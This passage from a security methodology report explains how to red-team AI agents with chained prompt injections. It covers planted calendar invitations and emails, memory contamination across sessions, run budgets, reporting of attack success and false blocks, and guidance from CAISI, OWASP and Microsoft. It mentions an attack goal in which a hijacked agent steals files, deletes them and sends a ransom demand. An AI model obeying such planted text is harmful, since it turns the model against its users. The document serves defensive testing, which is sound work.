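If an agent has memory, at least one test chain should continue into a later session. The tester lets the agent read the planted text, ends the session, removes the text from everywhere except the agent's memory, and makes a new request. The tester should try several requests and repeat each one with a clean memory for comparison.

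If an attack fails, the tester should revise the text for the link that failed and try again, up to a limit set in advance. The tester should hold back some user tasks until the end, so that the final result doesn't just measure how well the attack fits familiar tasks. A team that adjusts its guardrail on one set of chains also needs different chains to find out whether the guardrail has improved.

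Under this plan, testing three chains with three links each would take 540 runs, plus 60 complete runs. Doing all 600 by hand would take 20 to 30 hours, at two to three minutes each. A simulation would be much faster, though a few runs should use the real services.

The tests need repeating whenever the model, the tools or the guardrail changes, since a new tool, for example, can add a new attack route. Old attacks are still worth keeping because they can carry over to other models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports that in the public injection competition discussed earlier, attacks that had worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Attacks that worked on the most robust model available are therefore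 a better starting point for a test collection than attacks that worked on a weaker one.

### What a test report should state

The following entries are for an invented test of the budget-review chain with a guardrail in place.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Knew the product, its tools and the guardrail, but not the user's request or the contents of the mailbox |
| Attempts | Up to five revisions of each text, with no changes during the final runs |
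| Insertion points | One calendar invitation and one email, both from an outside account |
| Reach | The agent read the invitation in all 60 complete runs and the email in 20 |
| Repeated runs | 12 user tasks, five runs each; the attack succeeded in 4 runs, on two of the tasks |
| Harmless tasks blocked | The guardrail stopped 9 of 120 runs that contained no attack |

This information shows that the chain succeeded in about 7% of all runs but in 20% of the runs where the agent read the email. It also shows that the successes came from two tasks, which deserve a closer look. Reporting only "93% of attacks blocked" would hide both facts and wrongly credit the guardrail for the 40 runs in which the agent never found the email.

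Reports often mix up two kinds of attacker knowledge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* separates access to the model from knowledge of the particular case, such as the user's request and file names. Knowledge of the defence also matters. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and looks for suspicious tool calls that appear in both runs. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the design and 95% when it did.

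Testers should report how many harmless tasks a guardrail blocks alongside the attack success rate. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or another detector, ProtectAI.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports much of this programme but contains little about chains. The most practical advice is in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December. CAISI recommends adapting attacks to the system under test, examining each attack goal separately and allowing repeated attempts.

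CAISI based this advice on experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Its staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on other office tasks. The strongest new attack had an 81% success rate, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

In another experiment, CAISI tried five attack goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80%. If every goal had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, the success rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%. The lower result means that some goals remained hard to reach even with 25 attempts, which the average doesn't show. One of the goals required a long series of harmful actions, including stealing files, deleting them and sending a ransom demand. Although this task has multiple steps, it doesn't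 test an attack that uses several planted texts that depend on one another.

The UK AI Security Institute also helped analyse the public competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. The participants found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models. CAISI concludes that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. This is a good reason to repeat a chain test, but it isn't guidance on how to build one.

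OWASP's 2025 guidance is more general. It recommends adversarial testing of trust boundaries, limits on the agent's privileges, and human approval for risky actions, according to *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*. The recommendations listed there don't mention multi-step tests, but a team could reasonably read the one on trust boundaries as a request to test chains, since a chain crosses several of them. OWASP has since published a 2026 edition, which, according to Damianakis and Psounis, classifies injections partly by how they spread.

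Microsoft's request for multi-step tests, described earlier, is the most explicit. The company also lists attack types that should be mandatory in tests of any agent that handles live data or outside content. One is session context contamination, its name for planting misleading data early in a session. Microsoft doesn't say how many runs a team needs or what success rate would be acceptable.

More official guidance may follow. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has asked companies how they measure the security of their agents. In November 2026, NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft classification of attacks on AI systems that is meant to inform later standards and practice guides. The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until December 18 (NIST, 2026), so security teams still have time to ask for a standard way to test chains.
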